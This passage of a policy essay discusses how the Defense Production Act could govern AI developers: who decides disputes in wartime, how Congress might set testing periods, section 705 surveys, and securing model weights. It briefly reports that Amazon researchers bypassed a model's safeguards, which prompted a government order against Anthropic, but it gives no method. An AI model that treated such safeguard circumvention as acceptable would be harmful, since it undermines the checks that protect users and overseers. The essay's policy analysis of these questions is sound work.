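In a war, the Pentagon would probably win most disputes. The secretary or deputy secretary of defense approves DX ratings, and a president choosing between a military need and a civilian test would usually hear from the defense secretary first. Commerce could best influence decisions by writing the rules before a war, especially the conditions on scarce chips and the procedure for protecting tests. Baker suggested adding agencies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology to the interagency committee that advises the president on the Act, which would at least include people who understand testing.

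The government may not rely on formal procedures to decide whose warnings it hears. Rasser recounts that the June order against Anthropic followed a scramble of about 24 hours, after Amazon researchers reportedly bypassed the model's safeguards and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Amazon may well have been right to warn him, but it also develops AI models. A wartime government would need a quick way to check such claims before shutting down a company's main product.

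### What to do before a war

Some critics mainly fear that officials will use war powers to punish companies. Democratic Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim said after Hegseth's threat that Congress had not passed the Act to give him and Trump "tools to extort American companies". They warned that using the Act against American firms would "shatter the bipartisan consensus" behind it and weaken the country in its competition with China (Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026)). Neil Chilson, who leads AI policy at the free-market Abundance Institute, also worries about abuse.

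The senators' warning matters in practice because the Act's main powers expire unless Congress renews them. A president who used them in a political feud might not have them in a war. But the warning is against abusing the Act, and it would not rule out an order based on a real military need. Warren seems to want firmer safety rules as well as less arbitrary punishment, since she called the administration's voluntary review a "free pass" for AI developers.

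Rozenshtein argues that Congress should set the terms first because the values built into military AI are "too important to be resolved by a Cold War-era production statute". If Congress decided in peacetime whether the Pentagon may use AI to choose targets without human approval, a wartime order would not have to settle that question under a ten-day deadline. Rasser wants Congress to create a security review agency with its own emergency powers and safeguards against capture by industry, so that officials have options between doing nothing and shutting a model down.

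Congress has struggled even to keep the Act in force for more than a few months at a time, but it might pass a narrower law that guaranteed a minimum testing period and let a named official shorten it in writing. A president could still put speed ahead of testing, but there would be a record of who had decided and why.

Baker argued in a 2021 study that the Act could be used to govern AI, but that Congress urgently needed to update it. He thought the power to allocate resources might be useful in a war, or if another country made a decisive advance in AI. He saw more promise in section 705 for peacetime, when officials could use it to follow research and anticipate breakthroughs. He noted that the Commerce Department had last published an assessment of the American AI industry in 1994. Above all, he wanted Congress to clarify the Act before an emergency, including whether a company must make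 something it does not normally supply.

Events since then have mostly supported Baker. The Biden administration used section 705 much as he had suggested, and the central legal question in Hegseth's threat was an ambiguity that Baker had identified five years earlier and that Congress has still not resolved. In May 2026, *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, urged the administration to use the same title of the Act to require reports on cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. It also proposed that developers pass a government evaluation before they receive federal contracts.

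Others want the president to act on security now. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that the government should treat the security of frontier AI developers as its own responsibility, not a private business decision. Opponents of regulation reply that companies already have every reason to keep their models away from China. That is partly true, but those reasons reflect what a company would lose from a theft, not what the country would lose.

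The government has more reason to act now on security than on anything else, because secure facilities take so long to build. Security requirements would also raise fewer objections, since most developers want protection from spies and few voters would oppose it. The main risk is that officials would use the requirements to exclude a company they disliked or to keep outside researchers away from the models. Published standards and a right of appeal would reduce that risk. If Congress extends the Act beyond December 11, the president could begin with a section 705 survey of how developers protect their model weights.
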